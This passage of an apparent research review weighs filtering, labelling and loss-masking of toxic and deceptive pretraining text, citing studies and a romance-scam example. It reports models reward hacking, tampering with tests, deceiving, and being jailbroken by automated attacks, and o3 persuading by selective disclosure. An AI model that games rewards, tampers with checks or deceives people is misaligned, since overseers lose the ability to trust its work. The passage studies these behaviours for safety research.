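| Clean, weak | 36 | 25 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28 | 20 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 20 | 13 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 50 | 46 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16 | 20 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8 | 14 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 3 | 7 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became much less toxic than the clean model and lost almost no general ability. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen but greatly reduced general ability. The model's loss rose to 3.23, which means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 4%, compared with 7% before steering.

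The 4chan model compares less favorably when the two models are matched at similar loss. Its loss under medium steering was about the same as the clean model's under strong steering. At those settings, it was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8 against 20) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14 against 13). Its advantage is therefore clear for light steering, but depends on the test for heavy steering.

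The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Detection kept improving up to 25%, so the best mixture for detection contained more 4chan text than the best mixture for reducing toxicity. Li and colleagues don't treat 10% as a general rule and expect developers to find the right amount by experiment.

They saw a similar curve with more conventional post-training. When they trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, adding 10% 4chan text beforehand reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 30 to 13 and raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.73. This is more persuasive than the steering result because developers already use this kind of training and the loss barely rose. The 4chan text helped very little when models were trained on good answers alone. In a similarly surprising result, Tice and colleagues found that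 early exposure to stories of badly behaved AIs left a model better behaved after post-training.

Li and colleagues also tested the models with an automated attack that searches for prompts likely to produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 10% 4chan text. With 200 prompts, that is a difference of only 15 successes and could be due to chance. The result also isn't good evidence that knowledge of manipulation protects a model from manipulators, because the attack uses the model's internal calculations to find its prompts and doesn't have to persuade the model of anything.

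### Putting the detector somewhere else

A developer can also use a separate model to detect manipulative text and so reduce how much the main model produces. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared filtering a model's training text for toxicity with checking its output. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 25 continuations of a toxic prompt, there was an 87% chance that at least one would be toxic. The strictest training filter, which kept only 22% of the documents, reduced this to 41%. Leaving the training text unfiltered and checking the output reduced it to 31%. The check used a separate classifier to score up to four attempts at each continuation, and kept the first one rated harmless, or the least toxic if none was.

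This supports Longpre and colleagues' advice to value detection, but it weakens the case for putting toxic text into every model. The classifier learned from labelled online comments, so somebody had to train a model on toxic text, but it didn't have to be the one generating text. A company could likewise have a separate fraud detector read the clerk's incoming email. Filtering the training text still helped, since the strictest filter and the output check together reduced the figure to 8%.

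Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering can penalise harmless text. Classifiers tend to give high toxicity scores to text that mentions minorities, so strongly detoxified models became worse at writing about those groups, even positively. A manipulation filter might similarly remove accounts of an abusive partner's threats and excuses. A model would then learn less from people who have experience of recognising manipulation.

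### Do networks really mix up rare concepts?

Li and colleagues' explanation assumes that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the evidence for this in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had long pointed to single neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an early image model that reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape.

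thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts the new figure at about 70% of a random sample of 500. Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary and has promised a companion paper with more detail.

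Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is less impressed. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A finding about neurons also doesn't settle the question about directions. As the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates, superposition is not the same as a neuron responding to several concepts. A network can spread a concept over many neurons, so the directions for two concepts could overlap even if each neuron had a clear function.

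If Cammarata is right, a model trained on clean text would be more likely to confuse toxicity with related ideas, such as anger or slang, than with random ones. Extra examples could still help it tell toxicity apart from those related ideas. But Cammarata reports that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. A large model might therefore form a clear concept of toxicity from the small amount that gets past a filter, and gain less from added 4chan posts than Olmo-1B did. Li and colleagues' measurements still stand, but their explanation is a weaker reason to expect the same result in models hundreds of times larger.

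### From insults to lies

More importantly, these results may not apply to deception. The Perspective API's definition of toxicity, which Welbl and colleagues adopt, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. A reader can usually judge that from the comment alone, but can't always recognise a lie from its wording. "The supplier will withdraw unless we pay by five" is true if the director has such a supplier and a lie if a fraudster made the supplier up.

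This affects what a model can learn from an example. Slurs and insults in a 4chan post help a model connect it with other abuse. A copy of the Friday email, stored without comment among thousands of real business emails, looks like one of them. To predict its text, a model has to learn how such requests sound, but not that this one is false. Training on many such copies could make a model better at writing scams while doing little to help it detect them. It might even make detection worse by making scams look normal. A news report that prints the email and then describes the clerk's call to the real director shows that the request was false.

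Manipulation resembles toxicity more than deception does, because pressure often shows in the wording. A short deadline and a request for secrecy are visible in the email whether or not the invoice is real. ToxiGen also offers some hope that training text can teach more than a list of bad words. Much of its hostile text uses stereotypes and slights without slurs, and Li and colleagues' models still got better at spotting it. Spotting a stereotype takes knowledge of what people say about a group, though, and spotting a lie may instead require knowing what the speaker believes.

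Even a clearer internal concept may not be enough to detect lies. Astral Codex Ten reports that detailed maps of a model's concepts generally did no better than simpler methods at detecting lying by AIs. Cammarata considers "deception" a useful starting label but expects deceptive behaviour to involve several smaller parts. If so, there may be no single direction for extra training text to clarify, and a model that had learned to spot invented suppliers could still miss a misleading half-truth.

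Li and colleagues leave traits other than toxicity to future work. Researchers could test manipulation directly by pretraining models on increasing amounts of scam email, some with an account of how the fraud came to light and some without. They would then ask the models to distinguish new scams from genuine requests, and to write scams themselves. If only the emails with an explanation improved detection, developers would have good reason to keep news reports that explain scams and to delete or label scam emails that appear without an explanation.

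## The case for keeping descriptions and removing or labelling demonstrations

A developer can take a middle position by keeping explanations of scams but deleting or labelling the scams themselves. Roger Dearnaley's distinction between knowing facts and having skills helps show what this could achieve. Some facts, such as the blueprint of an atomic bomb, are better left out of a model and supplied from a controlled database in the rare cases when an authorised user needs them. Basic facts about deceit are different because they help people detect it as much as commit it. Deleting the fact that fraudsters like deadlines, for example, would hinder both the fraudster and a clerk trying to spot the fraud.

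Dearnaley treats deceiving people and recognising deceit as separate but overlapping skills. He compares them to the two halves of a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fakes and the other learns to tell them from the real thing. The two are separate models, so a good detector needn't be able to produce fakes. But the detector learns from fakes, and the generator improves by using the detector's output. The comparison therefore supports the idea that the skills are separate, but it doesn't suggest that a detector could learn without examples of fakes.

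According to *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, a deceiver has to invent plausible lies, preferably by modelling the victim's thoughts, and then keep the false story consistent and separate from the deceiver's own beliefs. A detector only has to find one flaw in a story that the deceiver may have to maintain for weeks.

Dearnaley doubts that filtering training text could reliably damage a model's ability to deceive without also damaging its ability to recognise deceit. He is more hopeful about methods that make a trained network forget. For pretraining, he proposes labelling deceitful text and leaving it in.

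### One romance scam in four documents

Suppose a man who claims to be Mark, an engineer on an oil rig, writes to a widow named Ellen every day for six weeks. He then asks her for $4,000 to get his wages through customs. This scam could appear in a model's training data as Mark's own messages, a police explainer, Ellen's account or a scene in a novel.

Mark's messages are the best training for a scammer. They show how often to write, how long to wait before mentioning money and what to say when Ellen asks for a video call. A model that learns to predict his next message is learning to write such messages itself. It could also learn that weeks of affection from an engineer at sea tend to end in a request for money, which would help it detect similar scams. But nothing in the messages shows that Mark doesn't exist, and the log may end while Ellen is still grateful to him.

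The police explainer lists signs of fraud, such as a job abroad, excuses for avoiding video calls and a sudden emergency. This directly teaches a model to detect scams, at least those that match the list. It also gives a would-be scammer an outline and a set of signs to hide. But the explainer contains no dialogue, so a model would have to work out Mark's messages from what it knew about love letters.

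Ellen's account describes what she saw each week, what she believed at the time and what turned out to be true. She explains why she excused the missing video calls and how her sister became suspicious. This is probably the most useful of the four documents for detection because it connects the early signs to the outcome. It would also interest a manipulator because it explains why the scam worked. If Ellen quotes Mark's messages, her account also contains a demonstration.

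A novelist can show Mark in a rented flat, making up the customs story while Ellen worries about his safety. Real chat logs rarely include a liar's thoughts alongside his words. The scene could teach a model to recognise a lie, especially if another character later sees through it, but it could also teach the model to plan one.

A rule that keeps descriptions and removes demonstrations easily separates the explainer from the raw messages. But Ellen's account and the novel mix description with demonstration, so a developer would have to apply the rule to sentences rather than whole documents.

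### Four ways to treat Mark's messages

If the developer deletes Mark's messages, the model neither practises writing them nor sees what they look like. Deleting them is simple when a file contains nothing else. Deleting only the quotations from Ellen's account would leave her reacting to missing messages, and deleting the whole account would lose her explanation.

The developer could instead have another model rewrite the messages as a description, such as "Over six weeks he gained her trust, then invented a customs fee." The description keeps the order of events and makes the deception explicit, which the log did not. A model trained on it practises explaining a scam. However, the description loses details of the wording that might help identify a real scammer, such as a stock phrase that appears in hundreds of other conversations. The model doing the rewriting also has to recognise the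 scam, or it will describe the exchange as a real romance.

Labelling keeps manipulative text in the training data and adds a tag to it, such as a marker for deceit. The model still learns to write Mark's messages, but it also learns to associate them with the tag. The developer can then steer the model away from tagged text when it is in use. Labelling therefore changes what the model tends to write without removing its ability to write manipulative text. It may also help detection, because a model trained to predict the tags has to learn which text should carry one.

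The remaining option is to mask the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. In ordinary pretraining, the model reads each token as context for later ones and is also penalised for failing to predict it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separate these two functions. A classifier marks some tokens as risky, and the penalty for a document becomes:

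loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the safe tokens only

The risky tokens stay in the text, so the model can use them to predict what comes next, but training never directly rewards it for producing them. In Ellen's account, the model would read Mark's customs story without any penalty for failing to predict it. It would then train on her next sentence: "My sister asked why an oil company would post his wages in cash." To predict that sentence well, the model has to work out what was odd about the story.

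Wang and colleagues also describe a harsher version, called unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for assigning probability to a risky token. The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token, so it is about 0.2 when p is 20% and about 2.3 when p is 90%. This version does more damage when the classifier is wrong, because it pushes the model away from harmless language. They applied it only to text that their classifier rated as definitely toxic, after finding that using it on doubtful text made the model slightly worse.

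In their experiments on toxic text, both versions improved recognition without increasing toxic output. The method may be harder to apply to lies, because people who reply to an insult usually treat it as one, while people who reply to a successful lie usually believe it. In the raw chat log, the safe text after each of Mark's messages is Ellen's trusting reply. If the developer masked only his side, the model would learn to answer like his victim. If the file contained only Mark's messages, masking them all would leave nothing to train on, just as deleting the file would.

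### Labelling compared with filtering

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, compared labelling toxic text with filtering it. They cut their training data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with the Perspective API. They added an instruction or a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." in front of most samples that scored 0.5 or more, and a non-toxic version in front of most that scored below 0.1. When they tested the model, they put the non-toxic label in front of each prompt.

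Labelling cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 61%, averaged over four training set-ups with models of 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Filtering, which replaced toxic samples with harmless ones, cut it by 17%. To test detection, the researchers gave the models 32 worked examples and asked them to judge whether posts were offensive, deliberately insulting, lewd or aimed at a group. Labelling improved the average score by 1.3%, and filtering by 2.5%.

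The paper's evidence that filtering harms detection comes from a separate comparison between two 357-million-parameter models. The researchers trained one on unfiltered data and the other on the same data with the most toxic 2.5% of documents deleted and not replaced. The filtered model's detection score was 8% lower, while its chance of producing a toxic continuation was only 4.6% lower. If filtering manipulation had the same effect, it would weaken detection more than it reduced manipulative output. But losing 2.5% of the documents seems unlikely to cause such a drop merely by leaving less to learn from, and chance may explain some of it because the comparison used only one model of each kind. The filter also removed whole documents, including any harmless pages in them, whereas the more successful filter removed only the toxic samples.

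The experiments don't establish that labelling preserves detection better than filtering does. In a larger test, on a model with 8.3 billion parameters, detection improved by 12.7% with labels and by 11.5% with filtering and replacement. Labels reduced toxic output much more, by 69.5% compared with 19.6% for filtering and replacement.

Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that the filtered model recognised toxic text partly because its training data contained so little of it, so the model would assign such text a low probability. This would help less in recognising Mark's writing as manipulative, because he writes much like a man in love.

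Most of the benefit of labelling also depended on putting the non-toxic label in front of the prompt after training. Without it, the reduction in toxic output was 54 percentage points smaller. One of the labels for toxic samples was an instruction to complete the text "in a toxic manner", which in effect trains the model to obey that request. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the toxic label to produce abuse. A developer who labelled Mark's messages as a romance scam would similarly teach the model to write one when asked.

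In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 124 million parameters to avoid toxic language, personal information or badly formatted Python code. In the method they call conditional training, a token before each sentence or line of code marks it as good or bad, and the finished model always starts writing after the good token. This reduced the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

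Filtering was often nearly as good at reducing unwanted output, and for Python code it was better. But for code and personal information, it reduced general ability more than any other method tested. Unlikelihood loss worked well against toxicity and much less well on the other two tasks. When another model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would bring out bad behaviour, models trained conditionally usually resisted them much better than models trained the ordinary way, though the attacks were still becoming more effective in the last round.

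Models that saw labels throughout pretraining also leaked less personal information than models that saw them only in the second half, with scores of 0.0013 and 0.0018. This supports acting during pretraining, though the experiment didn't measure whether labels improve detection of any kind.

The comparison with filtering is also inexact, because the labelled and filtered models differed in how strictly the researchers had judged the text as well as in what they did with it. In the discussion *Have you tested the AI's outputs when run in bad mode instead*, Korbak explained that the team had marked only about the safest 5% of sentences as good and the other 95% as bad. The filter kept the best 25% of documents and repeated them four times. The strict labelling threshold also means that the bad label conveys very little, because it covers most harmless sentences. To detect fraud as well, the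 label would have to be applied only to fraud.

### Tags for deceit

In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Dearnaley, impressed by Korbak's results, proposed extending the method to deception. A classifier would put tags around sentences in the training data in which the writer or speaker deceives someone or recommends deceit, but not around warnings about deceit. Mark's messages and a manual for romance scammers would be tagged, but the police explainer would not. In Ellen's account, only the lines she quotes would be tagged.

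The developer would then block the finished model from opening a deceit tag. The software would record the tag's probability before setting it to zero. A jump in that probability during a conversation would be a warning that the model was about to write something it classed as deceitful, perhaps because a user had jailbroken it. Dearnaley would use other tags in the same way, including those for power-seeking, criminality and fiction. A company could permit some of them for a novelist and forbid them in customer service.

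The same tags could help detect deceit in incoming text. Once a model had learned where deceit tags belong, a developer could run it on Mark's messages to Ellen and warn her if it tagged any as deceitful. This would give labelling a protective use that deletion lacks. But Dearnaley's proposal includes no experiment, and the model's tagging would be only as good as that of the classifier used to label its training data.

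He thinks this classifier's job is easier than catching a superintelligent AI in a lie, because it only has to flag text by people who wrote before it existed and weren't trying to fool it. He admits that skilled users could probably still jailbreak the finished model, and that an AI smarter than people might invent kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had made a tag for.

Wang and colleagues' more basic objection to control tokens is that the model still learns to produce the risky text, and the developer then has to stop it. This is especially a problem when a company publishes the model's weights, because anyone can remove the rule against opening a tag. Masking tries to avoid teaching the model to produce the text at all. Choosing between control tokens and masking resembles Casper's choice between suppressing an ability and leaving it out, except that both methods let the model read the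 text.

### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered, rewrote and tagged the training data for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had a version of GPT-4 rate about 10,000 web texts from 0 (harmless) to 5, then trained a small classifier on the ratings. They scored text with both this classifier and a larger language model and used the higher score, because they preferred false alarms to missed harmful text.

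A language model then rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. In one example, it turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a child's conversation with a parent, who explains that such pictures record a painful history of racism. The web page was already a description, so here the rewriting added moral context and left out facts, at least in the printed part of the conversation, which mentions neither Duluth nor 1920.

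For texts with scores of 4 or 5, the researchers generated conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request, on subjects including fraud, deception and disinformation. They then turned these conversations into articles, which they call moral education, explaining why the behaviour is wrong. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, with the tags amounting to about 5% of the text's length.

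A modified writing procedure uses the tags to steer the model's output. At each step, the software considers several possible continuations and checks how likely the warning tag is to follow each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, then chooses the most probable continuation from the rest.

The table shows the attack success rate, which is how often the models complied with harmful requests. All the models had gone through safety post-training and then further training on school mathematics problems, which tends to undo some of the safety training.

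| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus tags and the tag-guided search | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly more willing to help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think it had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. Adding rewritten text more than reversed the increase, and none of these changes to the data much affected average scores on general benchmarks. This is the best evidence here for replacing harmful text with explanations instead of just deleting it.

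It's only indirect evidence about detection, though, because a model can comply with a request that it recognises as harmful, or refuse one because it contains an alarming word. The refusals also teach something different from the text they replace. If the classifier gave Mark's messages a 5, the model would instead read a conversation in which someone asks for help with a romance scam and an assistant declines. The model would practise refusing scammers, but it might never see the messages a scammer sends to a widow.

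The search contributed much more than the tags alone to the result in the last row of the table. Without the search, the fully treated model still complied 23.0% of the time. Tags introduced only during post-training were less effective, with an attack success rate of about 30%. This supports Korbak's finding that labels work better when they come early.

Maini and colleagues describe their models as highly robust to the mathematics training, which overstates the result. Before post-training, the ordinary model had an attack success rate of 44.1%. Safety post-training reduced it to 1.6%, and training on mathematics problems then raised it to 38.8%. For the model with safer pretraining but no special search, the figures were 28.8%, 0.7% and 23.0%. Both models lost most of the gains from safety post-training. Safer pretraining left the model with a lower attack success rate after the mathematics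 training, which is valuable, but it did little to preserve the effect of post-training.

### Descriptions can teach behaviour too

The selective position assumes that a model can read about manipulation without becoming much more manipulative. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested whether descriptions alone can change what a model does. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. One, called Pangolin, answered every question in German. The researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, without examples of their answers, and then asked it to reply as one of them. To answer an English question as Pangolin, the model had to remember the description and act on it. The researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning* because the information the model needs is in its training data, not in the prompt.

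A model trained on one description repeated 300 times scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 different paraphrases instead raised accuracy to 17% without any demonstrations. It rose further when the training data included demonstrations by other chatbots, and larger models did better. Even small models could recall what a chatbot was supposed to do, but they were worse at doing it.

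The web contains thousands of differently worded warnings about romance scams, so it resembles the set-up that worked. Today's models are also far more capable than GPT-3, and the trend with size suggests they would be better at acting on such warnings. A model that had seen romance scams only in police explainers could therefore play a scammer competently if asked. But GPT-3 could already write German, and the descriptions only taught it when to do so. Berglund and colleagues note that a tougher test would use tasks with no examples in pretraining. It is harder to say whether a model trained without demonstrations could run a six-week deception than whether it could switch languages.

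Another experiment combined descriptions with rewards. The researchers trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews, giving it up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin quickly learned to write in German, and did so 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A model trained on nearly the same data, but without those descriptions, never learned to. Their average rewards were 9.16 and 0.95, respectively.

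A police explainer about scams could have a similar effect on a model that a company later rewards for sales. The explainer would only need to suggest a tactic, such as inventing a deadline, that the rewards then reinforced. This could happen even if the explainer didn't make the model more inclined to deceive anyone. Leaving out the scammers' own messages wouldn't prevent it.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published in January 2025 by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a test closer to the worry about dishonesty. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task properly. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Claude often does this and another in which it never does. Both sets discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from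 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second.

The reassuring documents, which described an honest Claude, also made the same model reason privately more often about how to maximise its reward. The rate rose from 0.5% to 2.2% with these documents, and to 7.3% with the documents about a cheating Claude. So a text that describes good behaviour can still make a model think more about the alternative.

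Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. In a smaller Claude model, it eliminated the increase in tampering with tests and nearly all of the increase in deception, although milder effects sometimes remained. The researchers had also trained the models on about 90 to 150 million tokens on a single subject, far more text than a few leaflets would contain.

More importantly, their documents described Claude and trained the models to believe something about how Claude behaves. Tice and colleagues likewise used documents about AI to change how often their models chose a misaligned action. A police explainer describes human criminals and warns readers to avoid them. It gives a model information about scams but much less reason to conclude that an AI assistant commits them. Someone who wanted to keep descriptions could therefore worry less about the explainer than about an essay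 predicting that AI systems will run romance scams.

However, a description's moral message may not control what the model later learns. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. They hoped that if the model later learned to cheat on coding tests, it would not generalize from this to bad behavior in other areas. The model seemed to absorb the message and defended it even in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Putting a similar message in the prompt during the coding training did prevent the wider misalignment.

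Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they were meant to overturn the model's existing association between cheating and being bad. When the researchers instead used documents to create a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, later training brought out those views as intended. This is mildly encouraging for police explainers, which are consistent with the rest of the training data on fraud. But the researchers also cite later work by Korbak and others (2026), which found that the effects of training on documents about good AI behaviour often disappear during further post-training.

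The documents also made the Llama model learn to cheat faster, and in nearly every run it was cheating within 10 to 15 training steps. Jose and Stastny attribute this both to the documents' information about how to cheat and to their favourable portrayal of cheating. An explainer about romance scams would describe how the scams work without portraying them favourably, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the information from that of the favourable portrayal.

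## Do theory of mind, persuasion and deception rest on one ability?

The objection to filtering rests on the claim that detecting and producing manipulation draw on the same knowledge. The obvious candidate is theory of mind, since deceiving someone and detecting deception both require working out what another person knows and wants. If persuasion, deception and detection all rested on theory of mind, text that taught one would teach the others, and a filter could hardly separate them. Psychologists have tested part of this claim by teaching young children about other people's minds and then seeing whether they lie.

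### Teaching children about other minds

Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, selected 42 three-year-olds who had told the truth in all ten rounds of a simple game. In each round, the child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the candy only by misleading her.

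The researchers randomly assigned the children to six sessions about what other people know and believe, or six about physical objects. In one exercise, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, a child opened a pencil box, found something else inside, and had to say what a person who hadn't looked would expect to find. Afterwards the first group lied in about six rounds out of ten and the second in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted for more than a month.

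Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, found a similar effect on polite lies. They studied 66 children, aged nine and ten, who had not pretended to like a disappointing gift. After four weekly lessons based on stories, the trained children were more likely than a control group to pretend, though the effect had faded six months later. But the lessons also partly taught children how to influence people, so the experiment can't isolate theory of mind as the cause. The stories included one about persuasion and one about a double bluff, and the teacher asked what a character could do or say to change another character's mind.

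It is also unclear which part of theory of mind matters. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Lying grew faster in children who understood that people want different things and that someone who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it. Understanding false beliefs, which the standard test measures, didn't predict lying. Self-control did, presumably because a child has to hold back the true answer before giving a false one. The Friday email also relies on fairly simple knowledge of what people want and what they have seen.

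Two reviews cited by Gao and colleagues found a small positive link between theory of mind and lying across many studies. Most of those studies measured both abilities without changing either.

The evidence on persuasion is also mostly correlational. In *Nimble negotiators*, Peterson and colleagues (2018) gave theory-of-mind tests to 167 children aged 3 to 12 and had them try to persuade someone in unscripted conversations. Some of the children were deaf or autistic, groups in which theory of mind often develops late. Older children in every group used more informative arguments, and the researchers connect this skill with theory of mind. Part of that connection may come from how psychologists measure persuasion. According to *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, they often score a child's persuasiveness by how well the child considers the other person's point of view,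 so a child who persuaded people in other ways would get a low score.

*It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detection in 128 Dutch-speaking children. The children heard a story about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her sons who put something there. Peter says he didn't put anything in her bed, and Tom says he didn't put an apple there, although she never mentioned an apple. The researchers found that 73% of the children picked Tom and explained what had given him away. Children who passed a false-belief test did better, even after the researchers controlled for age. Yeter and colleagues infer that telling and detecting lies partly use the same mental functions, but they didn't measure how well these children lied. They also note that another study of three-year-olds found no link between theory of mind and detection.

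### From children to text-trained models

The candy experiment shows that teaching a child about minds can be enough to make the child start lying, if the child already wants something and can speak well enough to mislead someone. This makes deleting examples of deception from training data a less promising way to prevent it. The remaining text would still contain a great deal about what people know and want, and a model trained on it could perhaps infer that a false statement would be useful.

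The experiment doesn't show that deception is impossible without theory of mind. The control children came to lie in some rounds even though their theory-of-mind scores hadn't improved. According to Gao and colleagues, both groups lied more and more as the researchers repeated the game over six days. A child who keeps losing candy may simply learn to name the other cup. A model could learn a similar trick from rewards, or copy a lie from its training text. Deliberate deception requires theory of mind, but under the functional definition in *AI Deception*, a model can deceive without meaning to.

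Children also learn in a different order from language models. They spend years learning about people before they tell strategic lies, and researchers can add lessons when a three-year-old is nearly ready. A language model reads stories about false beliefs, confessions by swindlers and the swindlers' own letters in one long training run. The candy experiment also added lessons, while filtering would remove text from a model's training data. The experiment didn't measure whether the trained children became harder to fool.

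Language models have done well on some of the tests that psychologists use with children. Keller and Eisenmann describe an evaluation in which GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief problems as six-year-olds do. They also describe how small changes to a story could mislead an older model, GPT-3.5. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When a researcher made the bag transparent, the model failed to recognise that the person's belief would change. Other researchers fixed many such errors by stating that the person could see through the bag. The models may therefore have failed more because they didn't infer what the person could see than because they didn't understand belief.

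A model can also pass a theory of mind test without thinking about beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that it could use the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. They wanted a test that models couldn't pass with such rules, so they made models find out what someone thought and then change it. They call this *planning theory of mind*.

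### Persuading a bot that responds only to facts

In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In a scenario about AI policy, for example, each proposal may raise or lower the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes.

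Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target prefers C. The persuader tells the target that A would speed up development, which the target likes, and that C would make the models less safe. The target switches to A. But if the persuader adds that B would increase both speed and public trust, the target chooses B. In every game, the persuader can win by revealing two of the facts the target is missing, but loses by revealing all of them.

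Winning therefore means telling the truth selectively, so that the target makes a choice it wouldn't make if it knew everything. The first version of the game, introduced in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), didn't let persuaders give false information. A winning persuader is more like the director who holds back a real invoice until Friday afternoon than the fraudster who invents one.

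In the *revealed* condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and could win with a single message. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader had to ask the target for this information. The target in the first experiment was a "rational bot" that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. It believed every fact it heard and always chose the proposal that best suited its preferences, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect.

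The researchers calculated how often a persuader would win by naming facts at random. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are ruinous and five make no difference. After n random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is:

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The part before the brackets is the chance of never naming a ruinous fact, and the part inside is the chance that both needed facts turn up among the other seven. The result peaks at about 7.5% with six picks. For the first experiment, the researchers rounded the chance level up to 10%.

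The researchers compared o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, with human persuaders. In the second experiment, the targets were people instead of the bot. They received likes and dislikes to act out and earned a bonus if they chose well. In the third, the targets used their own opinions, which the researchers had surveyed beforehand. The table shows how often each kind of persuader won.

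| Target | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: people | Revealed: o3 | Revealed: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 was much better than people at persuading the bot when it could see the bot's preferences, but no better than chance when they were hidden. In the hidden games, it asked an average of 4.7 questions about the bot's knowledge or preferences and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 and disclosed only 2.5. A persuader who named five or six facts at random would win about 7% of the time, so o3's questions don't seem to have helped.

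With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences. When these were hidden, the gaps of 17 and 6 percentage points could be due to chance. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

The researchers kept a game with a human target only if the target had initially chosen the proposal that best fitted the preferences on record. This rule excluded about half the completed games in the second experiment and 60% in the third. When they relaxed it, o3 still beat people in the revealed games of the third experiment, but its improvement from hidden to revealed games was no longer significant.

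### Why people were easier to persuade

For the hidden games of the second experiment, Moore and colleagues calculated that o3's disclosures to human targets would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, though they persuaded the humans 51% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 2% and 34%. So people also stopped planning their disclosures carefully when talking to other people. Moore and colleagues suggest that this planning takes effort, and that people save it for situations where nothing easier will work.

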